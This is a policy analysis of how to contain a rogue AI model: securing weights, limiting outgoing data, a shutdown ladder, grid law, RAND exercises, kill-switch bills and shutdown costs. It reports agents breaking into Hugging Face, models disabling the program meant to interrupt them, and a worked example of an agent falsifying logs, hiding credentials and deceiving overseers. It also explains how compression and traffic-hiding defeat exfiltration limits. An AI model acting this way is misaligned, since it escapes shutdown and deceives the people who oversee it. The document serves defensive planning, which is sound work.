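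RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in 2024. Current chips still fall short of the draft standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, so the AI chip can't enforce it alone. Vendors don't claim that their commercial designs can withstand someone who physically opens the hardware. An attacker might also get the weights out by combining operations that the chip allows individually. The draft suggests allowing only software that engineers have checked for this possibility.

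The most secure design would be hard to operate. Each group of machines with access to the weights would sit in one building, without a direct network connection to similar groups elsewhere, and staff would carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. A developer that depends on multi-site training would have to choose between training quickly and meeting level 5.

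### How long a limit on outgoing data can hold

A limit on outgoing data works even if the attacker controls every server. The developer puts all the machines that hold the weights behind a connection that physically can't send more than a fixed amount per day. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a 1-terabyte file takes 100 days to send. The limit applies equally to a spy, a criminal and the model itself, because it doesn't depend on recognizing who is sending the data or why.

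The 100-day figure assumes that the attacker sends the file at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that a thief could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality. A thief can compress weights more than usual because the compressed model doesn't have to run quickly, and some extra training can repair the damage afterwards. The paper's main tests were on small open-weight models, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones, although there were signs that larger models compress better.

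The compression ratios are relative to 16 bits per parameter, so a 16-fold reduction means 1 bit per parameter, or 125 gigabytes for a trillion parameters. The table adds an assumed 5 percent chance per day that the defenders notice the theft.

| What the attacker sends | Size | Days at 10 gigabytes a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 100 | 0.6% |
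| The same model at 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 50 | 8% |
| The same model at 1 bit (16-fold compression) | 125 gigabytes | 12.5 | 53% |
| The same model at 0.16 bits (100-fold compression) | 20 gigabytes | 2 | 90% |
| A model with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits | 50 gigabytes | 5 | 77% |

An attacker would probably need longer than the times in the table, because the connection also carries legitimate data. If it can hide its data in only a tenth of the traffic, each transfer takes ten times as long. A developer can also regularly rearrange the model's internal parts without changing its answers, as Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests. Pieces sent on different days would then fit together only if the attacker corrected for the changes.

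A daily limit only gives the developer more time to react, so its value depends on how quickly the developer acts. OpenAI's agents stayed active for 22 days after the June alert. In that time, a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would have let out 220 gigabytes, which is less than a quarter of the uncompressed file but more than the whole file compressed to 1 bit per parameter. The limit would have been much more useful with the faster response that OpenAI has since adopted.

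Someone could bypass the network connection and carry the weights out of the data center, because a drive that holds all of them fits in a pocket. Redwood Research therefore imagines a data center with a single entrance, where guards scan everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups and watch one another. These measures would also make it harder for a rogue model to get its weights out through a human accomplice.

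### Leaving room for customers' answers

A limit on outgoing data has to be high enough for the service to work. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post from 2026, roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out 1 terabyte of text a day. A daily limit of 10 gigabytes would let through 1 percent of that. If OpenAI served all its customers from one protected site and set the daily limit at 1 terabyte, the weights of a 1-terabyte model could be copied out in a day. A reader of the post estimated a similar ratio of daily text to model size for Google, with perhaps 1 to 10 terabytes of text per data center per day and models of 1 to 10 terabytes.

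Smaller operations fit more easily within a limit on outgoing data. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second produces about 8.6 megabytes a day at 2 bytes per token, so a limit of 10 gigabytes could cover a day's output from about 1,150 agents. Developers can reduce the outgoing data further by sending out only the models' final answers, without their intermediate reasoning.

Developers can also compress the text. In Redwood Research's scheme, the protected site and an outer data center both have a copy of a weaker model that the developer could tolerate losing. The strong model writes an answer, and the protected site encodes it using the weaker model's predictions, so that words the weaker model predicted take up almost no space. The outer data center uses its own copy to restore the text and sends it to the customer.

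*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such methods work. Adapting the weaker model to the subject of the conversation shrank the text to about a tenth of its original size. For the terabyte service, this would allow a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, and copying out the uncompressed weights would take 10 days. Asking the strong model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible shrank the text to about 3 percent of its original size on mathematics and coding problems, which would allow an even lower limit.

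Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme method sends only ten bits per problem. A small model attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and a stronger model answers them. This closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests, but only 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. If the method always worked, the terabyte service's output would fit under 10 gigabytes a day. It often fails, so they use ordinary compression as a fallback.

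Better compression helps the attacker as well. If the developer lowers its limit to 100 gigabytes a day and the attacker shrinks the weights to 125 gigabytes, the theft again takes little more than a day at full capacity. A careful attacker would have to go more slowly, because customers would quickly notice if they got no answers for a day. Still, the developer's compression and the attacker's largely cancel out for a mass-market service. A limit on outgoing data is much stronger for a model that the developer is still testing or uses only internally, because very little data has to be sent out.

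This may explain why experts disagree about limits on outgoing data. RAND reports a heated debate between people who thought such limits extremely useful and others who thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A Redwood Research author gave a 25 percent chance that a limit could cheaply force attackers to break physical security, and a 60 percent chance that it would at least be a useful extra defense. According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

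### What the law requires

The United States briefly planned to control weights directly. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, introduced in January 2025, would have required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted open-weight models. No known model had crossed that threshold at the time. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

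General export law still restricts transfers to sanctioned parties and weapons programs. The department's November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips and computing capacity. The EU requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. Neither requirement specifies a RAND level, so a company could comply at level 2 or 3 if regulators accept its reasoning.

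An export license would do little against a rogue model, because neither the model nor a thief would apply for one. It could affect where a company lawfully places its copies, for example by requiring strong security for hosting a model abroad. A domestic rule would be more useful if it set a minimum level of security for every copy of a dangerous model, including those that cloud companies host.

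### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it immediately gives up control over copies. RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value. Mistral can remove Large 4 from its website, but it can't delete the copies that people have downloaded. The developer's last chance to prevent outsiders from running the model is therefore before it publishes the weights.

Open-weight models also limit how long security at closed laboratories can keep an ability from spreading. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. If that gap holds, a 100-day delay in a theft lasts nearly as long as open models take to catch up. But the gap is an average over many tasks and may be longer or shorter for a dangerous skill such as hacking. A stolen model can also be misaligned in ways that an equally capable open model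 is not, so delaying its theft has a benefit that this comparison leaves out.

Closed weights don't guarantee safety either. In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services.

A developer has several options after release, but all of them depend on other people's cooperation:

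- Websites that host models can remove the file, which mainly stops people who haven't downloaded it yet.
- Companies that run the model for customers can filter its use or withdraw it.
- Software makers can repair the flaws that the model is able to exploit.
- The developer can help GPU providers recognize the model.

Some of these measures work better before release. A developer could offer the model only through an API for several months, give security teams early access, and publish the weights once those teams have fixed the most serious flaws. If the model turns out to be misaligned during those months, the developer can still withdraw it.

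### Guarding weights or compute at three moments

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats chip security and weight security as separate tools for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. The value of each tool against a rogue model depends on how far the model's weights have spread.

| Moment | Guarding the weights | Guarding compute |
|---|---|---|
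| Before a leak | Protects a few known copies, and the developer can start alone | Needs many companies and leaves small rentals uncovered |
| First hours | Can interrupt the transfer or delete the first copies | Can stop the first machines that run the model, if someone finds them |
| After spread | Protects only other models and newer versions | Can still limit how many agents run |

Before a leak, weight security offers more protection than compute controls for the same effort. It can keep a rogue model from surviving outside its developer's servers, which compute controls can't realistically do. But identity checks and chip registers take years to set up, so governments can't wait for a leak to start on them. Weight security also doesn't prevent anyone from building a similar model. A later report by RAND explains that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents and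 people's heads, which makes them much harder to contain than a file. Training a new model with them still takes a large amount of compute.

In the first hours, whether the weights get out depends mostly on the speed of the connection. In the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to act on the July 19 alert, an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second could have sent Mistral Large 4's weights 22 times. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, only 2.3 gigabytes could have left.

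If the whole file has left, the developer's connection logs may show where it went, and the company that owns the receiving server can freeze the account before the file moves on. GPU providers can check new rentals that have enough memory to hold the model. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights, can help prove where a recovered copy came from. Brown and colleagues found them cheap and reasonably robust, although they don't prevent theft. All of this requires the developer to report the leak immediately, even before it knows how much has left.

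After the weights have spread, securing the original file no longer helps, and compute controls become the main way to limit the number of agents. The developer should still protect its newer models, because a rogue model that can't steal them has to rely on open-weight releases or small improvements of its own to keep up.

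## Ordering a shutdown

Once a rogue model's weights have spread, limiting its growth depends on stopping it wherever investigators find it. Colgan and colleagues arrange the ways of doing this in six steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. They consider only US authorities and the facilities where US frontier models are in active use.

In the table, the rungs and actors are theirs. The last two columns are rough judgments.

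| Rung | Who acts | Authority in the United States today | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | Control of their own systems | Minutes to months |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, revoked credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Ownership of the accounts, terms of service | Minutes, once someone decides |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Ownership or rental of the servers | Minutes to hours |
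| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data-center operator | Lease terms, or a court order | Hours if the operator is willing, days or more through a court |
| 5. Forced network disconnection | Companies that carry internet traffic, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Ill-suited laws, untested laws, or both | Hours to days |
| 6. Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | No fast lawful route | Minutes for the switch, much longer for the order |

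### What the developer can do

Every later measure depends on someone noticing the problem, and OpenAI began stopping its agents only six days after they had finished breaking into Hugging Face. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examined whether outsiders could detect such cases from public information. The researchers interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 kinds of trace that a rogue model might leave. They concluded that the most reliable place to look is network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the strongest models, because an agent that reasons through an API must contact one of them at every step. Monitoring this traffic would miss a copy running on its own GPUs.

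They think outsiders are unlikely to spot a model that is copying itself between machines, but that someone with a regulator's access to company records is likely to. They also think public information alone can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with much confidence. They had no confirmed case to test their methods on. They warn that people check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful, so a company's internal monitoring may weaken as its agents improve.

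The second step is to disconnect the agent from networks and cancel its passwords and keys. This fails if the agent has credentials that nobody knows about, and Colgan and colleagues note that agents under test have already obtained and used such credentials. A company can instead cancel every credential the agent could have reached, but this also locks out its own staff until it issues new ones, which it has to do from a system the agent can't read.

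On the third rung, the developer shuts down the model itself, but this does not stop copies from running on other people's machines. The government can sometimes force this step using a law with another purpose. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic effectively caused a global shutdown, though it concerned foreign users rather than a model out of control.

An agent that uses an API could also switch to another company's model. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen argues that the software loop behind such an agent, which he calls the "harness", may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and is often spread across several computers. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it. This is too pessimistic if providers warn one another, because each can refuse the same customer. The new model may also refuse to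 continue what the old one was doing, particularly if the problem lay in the old model's weights.

The off switch must also be out of the agent's reach. In experiments described in Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), some models changed or disabled the program that was about to interrupt them, so that they could finish their task.

### Reaching the building and its network

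Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI in a single building "could be trivially easy". The physical step is easy, since the operator can switch off the machines or unplug the network. But Colgan and colleagues point out that the operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach, or the agent may have compromised the operator's systems. A court order can compel an unwilling operator, but it takes time.

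An operator may understandably hesitate, because the tenant pays its bills and may be owed compensation if the accusation is false. In a colocation data center, the operator would only need to switch off that tenant's machines, but it has to know which ones they are. If the agent has also broken into other tenants' machines, it could keep running in the same building.

If the operator won't act, authorities could try to cut the building off from outside, but they would have to reach every company that carries its traffic. If there are ten companies, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60 percent. A single remaining connection could be enough to copy the weights out of the building. Authorities should therefore start with the operator, who can disconnect all the cables at once.

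### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue model's power quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid don't provide for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial facility, or for the possibility that software in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the model could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

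Governments have some emergency powers over large electricity users, but these exist to prevent blackouts. On June 30, 2026, the US Department of Energy issued an order for the PJM region, which covers 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia. According to BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (2026), the order allows data centers and other major facilities to be put on backup power as a last resort before an energy emergency alert. Combs (2026) reports in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that an October order lets a power distributor direct large customers to their backup supplies. Texas has a law on disconnecting large users in power emergencies, according to *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers are changing strategy*.

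These measures free up electricity for other customers, and they work even if every data center keeps computing on its own generators. An order to stop a rogue model would need a different legal purpose and would have to cover the generators too. The existing schemes could still be a useful starting point, because they give utilities a reason to work out how to reach large customers quickly.

Colgan and colleagues report that backup power kept data centers running in two recent events in which they lost their grid connection. These were probably the sudden drops in demand that Savalia (2026) describes in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. In 2026, data centers in the PJM region took 3 gigawatts of demand off the grid within seconds. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, had investigated a similar event from 2024. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*,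 places the 2026 event in Virginia and argues that reliability rules need updating. An order to disconnect several large sites could cause a similar drop, so the grid operator would need advance warning.

If officials cut only the grid connection to a site with two days of generator fuel, the model might detect the switch to generators and would then have two days to send its weights elsewhere. Disconnecting the network first, then switching off the machines, would be safer. Between the two steps, investigators could also copy the machines' memory, which might show where the model has been and which credentials it holds. Cutting grid power would have little effect on a very small deployment, because eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts before cooling, which a portable generator can supply.

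### When a power cut would be wanted

In a catastrophe that threatened civilization, officials might simply disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues therefore base their case on a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately capable system runs on hardware that investigators can identify, but no developer can shut it down through software. They describe four ways in which the earlier rungs could fail:

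- The developer is unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons.
- The developer is unable to act because the system operates on its own.
- The system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it.
- Nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost.

If each of these had an independent 10 percent chance of happening, all four would occur together once in 10,000 cases. But a hostile system would try to bring about all four together. Colgan and colleagues argue that they are not independent, because a capable system could deceive, persuade or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, and give them false records.

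In their worked example, a mid-sized firm's agent, built on a licensed model, attacks a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It runs in a colocation data center and falsifies its logs. The agent creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders.

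The developer can't stop the agent and the firm doesn't know that it should, so the data center's operator would have to shut it down. Victims would have to trace the attacks to the building and then convince the operator, or a judge, that a tenant with clean records is the source. The firm might deny this in good faith and offer its logs as proof, not knowing they were falsified. A judge would need evidence from outside the firm, such as the victims' own network records.

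Colgan and colleagues find five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They think that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the courts are the realistic route and cutting power from the grid is at best a weak backstop. They don't propose a new law, but they criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out that decision.

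They limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and they say that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. That is plausible for a small model, or for a harness that uses an API. A large model needs a suitable server, but its weights could still leave before a shutdown order arrived if the response were as slow as OpenAI's was in July and the site didn't limit outgoing data.

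### A rehearsal with officials

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on "Robot Insurgency", an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. A total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, played members of the Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

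In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and they did not communicate.

Before they knew who was responsible, players looked for measures that would help in any case. They chose to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In all four runs, they also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do so on a large scale. In the second turn, they wanted to attack the agents but did not know how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating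 one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics.

They couldn't settle several questions:

- They couldn't tell who had attacked. An attack by China would have been an act of war, while a rogue AI called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The players thought that they couldn't prepare for both at once.
- They had no list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's broad list of critical sectors.
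- They didn't know how much harm their own emergency measures would do to the economy and society.
- In the two runs that discussed public messaging, they disagreed about what the public should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

The exercise is good evidence of what officials would lack in a crisis, but not of whether a shutdown would work. In the scenario, the agents spread worldwide between the two turns whatever the players chose, so nobody could win by acting early. Two-thirds of the participants were analysts, not officials, and the group had only two hours for a problem it had never seen. Smith and colleagues want to repeat the exercise with more carefully developed options.

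The players' choices suggest how to deal with uncertainty about the attacker. Isolating a data center helps whether a foreign state, a criminal or a rogue model is using it, so a law could let officials isolate a facility once they can show that an attack is coming from it, without first proving who or what is behind the attack.

### Three options for the whole world

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND paper, examines three extreme measures that a country could in principle take alone and at short notice to stop agents everywhere once they have spread that far. According to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), none of the measures is reliable, and all involve great uncertainty, catastrophic side effects and serious practical barriers.

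**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. The United States caused a powerful pulse in 1962 when it set off a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, according to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. A pulse used against the machines running a rogue model would also hit hospitals and power stations in the same area, while copies of the model in other regions, or on drives in a shielded room, would survive.

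One way to shut down the global internet would be to interfere with the protocols that pass information between networks. But 112.ua reports that a complete shutdown might be practically impossible because there are so many cables and so much redundancy. Without the internet, a copy of the model on a local machine would keep running, but it could no longer spread or coordinate with other copies. Defenders would also lose their own means of coordinating.

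The government could release **specialized "tool AI"** built to fight the rogue model. This could do less physical damage than the other two options, but the defending programs would have to run on a great many machines, often without the owners' consent. If the programs could spread on their own, the government would also need a reliable way to stop them.

If officials fail to isolate the first few data centers, they can't count on any of these options to make up for it. Vermeer's paper is a preliminary study of selected options, so it doesn't rule out a better one. But players in the RAND exercise considered pulse weapons, which a RAND researcher later found unreliable.

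### Bills and orders on kill switches

Two proposals in Congress would require AI developers to be able to stop their models. Under a bill introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, a developer could first slow a model down or restrict its access, then stop it completely if the danger grew. In a catastrophic emergency, the secretary of homeland security, together with other agencies, could order the intervention. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the shutdown switch mainly with developers, according to Világgazdaság.

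The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reported in September that the federal Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security this power, had stalled. Some Republican senators oppose such bills, which will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

California Governor Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026, that sets up a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety. The panel must consider a kill switch for advanced models. The order doesn't itself require anyone to build one, but it is a change in position for Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed a bill that would have required one.

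Giving either the government or developers control of the shutdown switch has drawbacks. A government that controlled it would gain great power over private companies. Developers know their systems better, but they lose money and fall behind competitors whenever they stop. As a compromise, developers could operate the switch and the government could order them to use it, with a court reviewing each order soon afterwards.

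Both federal bills place their main duty on developers, so they would help most on the third rung. In the example of the mid-sized firm, the developer of the original model could comply fully and still have no way to stop the agent. A bill that also covered whoever runs a modified copy would apply to the firm, but someone would still have to tell the firm that its logs were false.

### Preparing an order that works

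Officials need to assemble a list of data centers before an emergency. For each site, it should give the operator's 24-hour contact, the network carriers, the utility, the generators and any tenants whose work protects lives. A country could begin with the large clouds and the specialized GPU clouds, which are few enough to call regularly. It can't list every room with eight GPUs, so officials would still have to investigate to find small deployments. They should keep a copy of the list on paper, because a rogue model could read or alter an online version.

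The law should allow narrow orders. For example, an official could order an operator to disconnect one tenant's machines from the network for 24 hours, and a judge would then decide whether to extend the order. Disconnecting the network first makes a mistake easier to correct, since the machines keep their data and can go back online the next day. The law should also cover backup generators, protect operators that obey in good faith from lawsuits, and compensate tenants who turn out to be innocent.

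A written test should define when control has been lost. A UN scientific panel describes it as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That definition still leaves room for argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its computing infrastructure in July, although the company could end the tests once it decided to. A test based on observable facts would be quicker to apply. An official could check whether an agent has kept running after a stop command, used credentials it wasn't issued, or started copies on machines it wasn't assigned.

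The law also has to specify how many people must agree. Suppose each of five officials has a 90 percent chance of being reachable and approving the order within an hour in a real emergency, and a 5 percent chance of approving it in a false alarm.

| Approvals required | Chance of an order within an hour in a real emergency | Chance of an order in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | More than 99.9% | 23% |
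| Any 2 of 5 | More than 99.9% | 2.3% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.1% |
| All 5 | 59% | Practically zero |

Three of five is a good compromise under these assumptions. But the calculation treats the officials' judgments as independent, and they wouldn't be if all five relied on the same falsified logs. At least one official should therefore have evidence that doesn't come from the company concerned.

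Drills would show how long each step takes. The most useful measurement is the time from the first alert until the machines are off the network. For a site with a connection of 1 gigabit per second and no limit on outgoing data, that time should be well under two and a half hours, because a model like Mistral Large 4 could be copied out by then. Operators should also practice stopping their generators, at least on a test system. Some drills should take place without ordinary phones and email. Participants in one of the RAND runs pointed out that a rogue agent might have compromised those.

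An American order has no force over a data center in another country, so no step on the ladder can stop a model that gets its weights abroad unless someone there is ready to act. Players in all four RAND runs thought that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before a crisis. Governments could start by exchanging emergency contacts and agreeing on what evidence each needs before it isolates a machine. They could also agree to disconnect a suspected copy for a few hours while they examine the evidence, a much smaller step for a foreign government than shutting down a whole data center on another country's word.

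## Weighing the cost of a broad shutdown

Disconnecting one suspected copy for a few hours does little harm. If investigators can't tell where a rogue model is running, officials may consider a broad shutdown, which stops AI inference at many providers at once, including lawful use. Even with a clear legal power to order one, they might hesitate over the harm it would cause until it was too late for the order to do much good.

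### What a day without AI would cost

Lost sales are the easiest cost of a broad shutdown to estimate. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Together, that is about $370 million a day. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the total leaves out Google, Microsoft and every smaller seller. It is best treated as a minimum, because customers presumably get at least as much value from AI as they pay for it.

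The work that customers couldn't do is harder to value. One guide is the failure of Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, for nearly 24 hours in November 2026. According to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026), the consulting firm Anderson Economic Group estimated that the failure affected roughly 420 million people and cost employers and users about $7 billion, or $17 per person affected. But 420 million is close to Microsoft's whole user base, and according to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*, that is not the number of people affected. If only half of those users lost service, the cost was about $33 per person affected.

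Nobody knows how many people depend on AI at work in the same way. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) lists more than 20 million paid seats for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and about 950 million monthly users for Google's Gemini, though many Gemini users probably ask it personal questions rather than use it for work. The table below uses 20 million people as a low estimate and 400 million as a high one. Most of them could manage a day without AI more easily than one without email, but a company whose customer service relies on AI agents would lose much more than $17 per employee.

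Services built on AI could fail too. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, quoted by CRN, a website can move to servers in another region when one region fails, but AI hardware is specialized and scarce. In a broad shutdown, rival providers would also be down. The table's benchmark for one such failure is the nationwide halt to take-offs that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered on November 13, 2026, after a communications fault. Anderson Economic Group estimated the loss at $1.9 billion.

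| Loss per day | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of OpenAI and Anthropic | $370 million | $370 million |
| Work that depends on AI, at $17 per person | $340 million | $6.8 billion |
| Failures of services built on AI | None | $3.8 billion, for two failures as costly as the FAA's halt |
| Total without double counting | About $0.4 billion | About $11 billion |

The total counts lost work but not lost sales, because the value of AI's work to customers already includes what they pay for it. At $4 billion a day, a shutdown of two and a half days would cost $10 billion. Anderson Economic Group gives a similar figure, $10.7 billion adjusted for inflation, for the 2003 blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

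The loss could be much higher if AI becomes essential to everything a company does. For *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026), Oxford Economics and Splunk, a software firm owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,000 executives at the world's largest companies. Splunk puts the cost of downtime at about $900,000 an hour, according to CRN. At that rate, 2,000 such companies would lose about $43 billion if they stopped completely for 24 hours. AI isn't yet that deeply embedded, and Splunk has an interest in a high number because it sells tools for preventing downtime. But an order covering every AI chip would cause losses closer to that figure than one limited to general-purpose models, since it would also stop advertising and recommendation systems.

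### Evidence from real interruptions

No government has ever stopped AI inference across many providers. The closest evidence comes from accidents, internet shutdowns and suspensions of single models.

| Interruption | Cause | Duration | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | Several days | Possibly over $1 billion |
| Iran's internet, January 2026 | Government filtering | About 19 days | No estimate |
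| Google Gemini, June 2026 | Database fault | 7 hours, with full recovery after almost 15 | No estimate |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government order | 19 days | No estimate |
| OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models, September 2026 | Company decision | 11 days | No estimate |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Software bug and overload | Nearly 24 hours | $7 billion |
| US take-offs, November 2026 | FAA order after equipment failure | Under 5 hours | $1.9 billion |

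The CrowdStrike failure showed that disabling a small share of computers can disrupt essential services. *What we know 4 days after a software update brought down computer* (Sottile, 2024) reports that the update disabled an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of the total, yet it disrupted airlines, hospitals and 911 services, and delays continued four days later. The head of Anderson Economic Group made an early guess that the failure cost $1 billion, and the same firm later put the cost of a day without Outlook and Teams at seven times as much. Either the second failure was far worse or such estimates can be wrong by a factor of several.

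The aviation figures are easier to check. Alaska Airlines expected to lose $50 million from about 400 cancellations after its own IT failure and a cloud provider's outage in autumn 2025, or $125,000 per cancelled flight (*Our continued commitment to resilience and reliability*). UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports about 12,500 cancellations on the day of the FAA's order, which works out at roughly $150,000 each. The two figures are fairly close, although the halt didn't cause all of the cancellations and Alaska counted only its own losses.

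Accidental outages are an imperfect guide to the effects of an ordered shutdown. They come without warning, which makes them more damaging, but engineers start repairing them at once. An order could give users an hour's notice and then keep the systems off for days. Iran's government kept national internet traffic near zero for almost three weeks, which shows that a determined state can sustain a very broad shutdown. However, it did not have to persuade voters or private firms that the benefits outweighed the losses.

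The Commerce Department's June order, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, is the best evidence that an American government will force a commercial model off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the launch. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood that it was worried about a way around the model's safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

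Concern about disruption evidently didn't delay that order, but the disruption was also unusually small. Few businesses could have come to depend on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The evidence behind the order also looks weak in hindsight. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, officials acted too quickly.

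OpenAI's pauses show that a company will stop its own use of a model at considerable expense. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped frontier inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" from the stronger security requirements that followed. In September, it paused training and internal inference again for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Neither pause applied to customers, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up nearly $200 million a day in sales.

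### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the cost of a shutdown with the harm that it can be expected to prevent. Officials should order it if:

probability that the system is dangerous × harm it would do × share of that harm the shutdown averts > cost of the shutdown

Suppose a shutdown costs $10 billion and would avert 20 percent of a $1 trillion harm. If the danger is real, it saves $200 billion, so it is justified whenever the probability is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percent. The share averted matters as much as the size of the harm:

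| Share of harm averted | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 100% |

If the share were only 1 percent, even officials certain of the danger would only break even. There are good reasons to fear that the share would be low. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told Gulf News (2026) that a self-replicating model could reappear in Russia after officials had shut it down elsewhere, although he thinks this is unrealistic with today's large models. Copies on private machines would also keep running. Even if it missed the rogue model, a broad shutdown would switch off the AI that defenders use. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defense against other models.

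The size of the harm is just as uncertain. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). If the harm is $300 billion and a shutdown averts 20 percent of it, the probability needed to justify the shutdown rises from 5 to 17 percent. Deaths should be counted too and could greatly lower the required probability, but officials would have to put a value on them.

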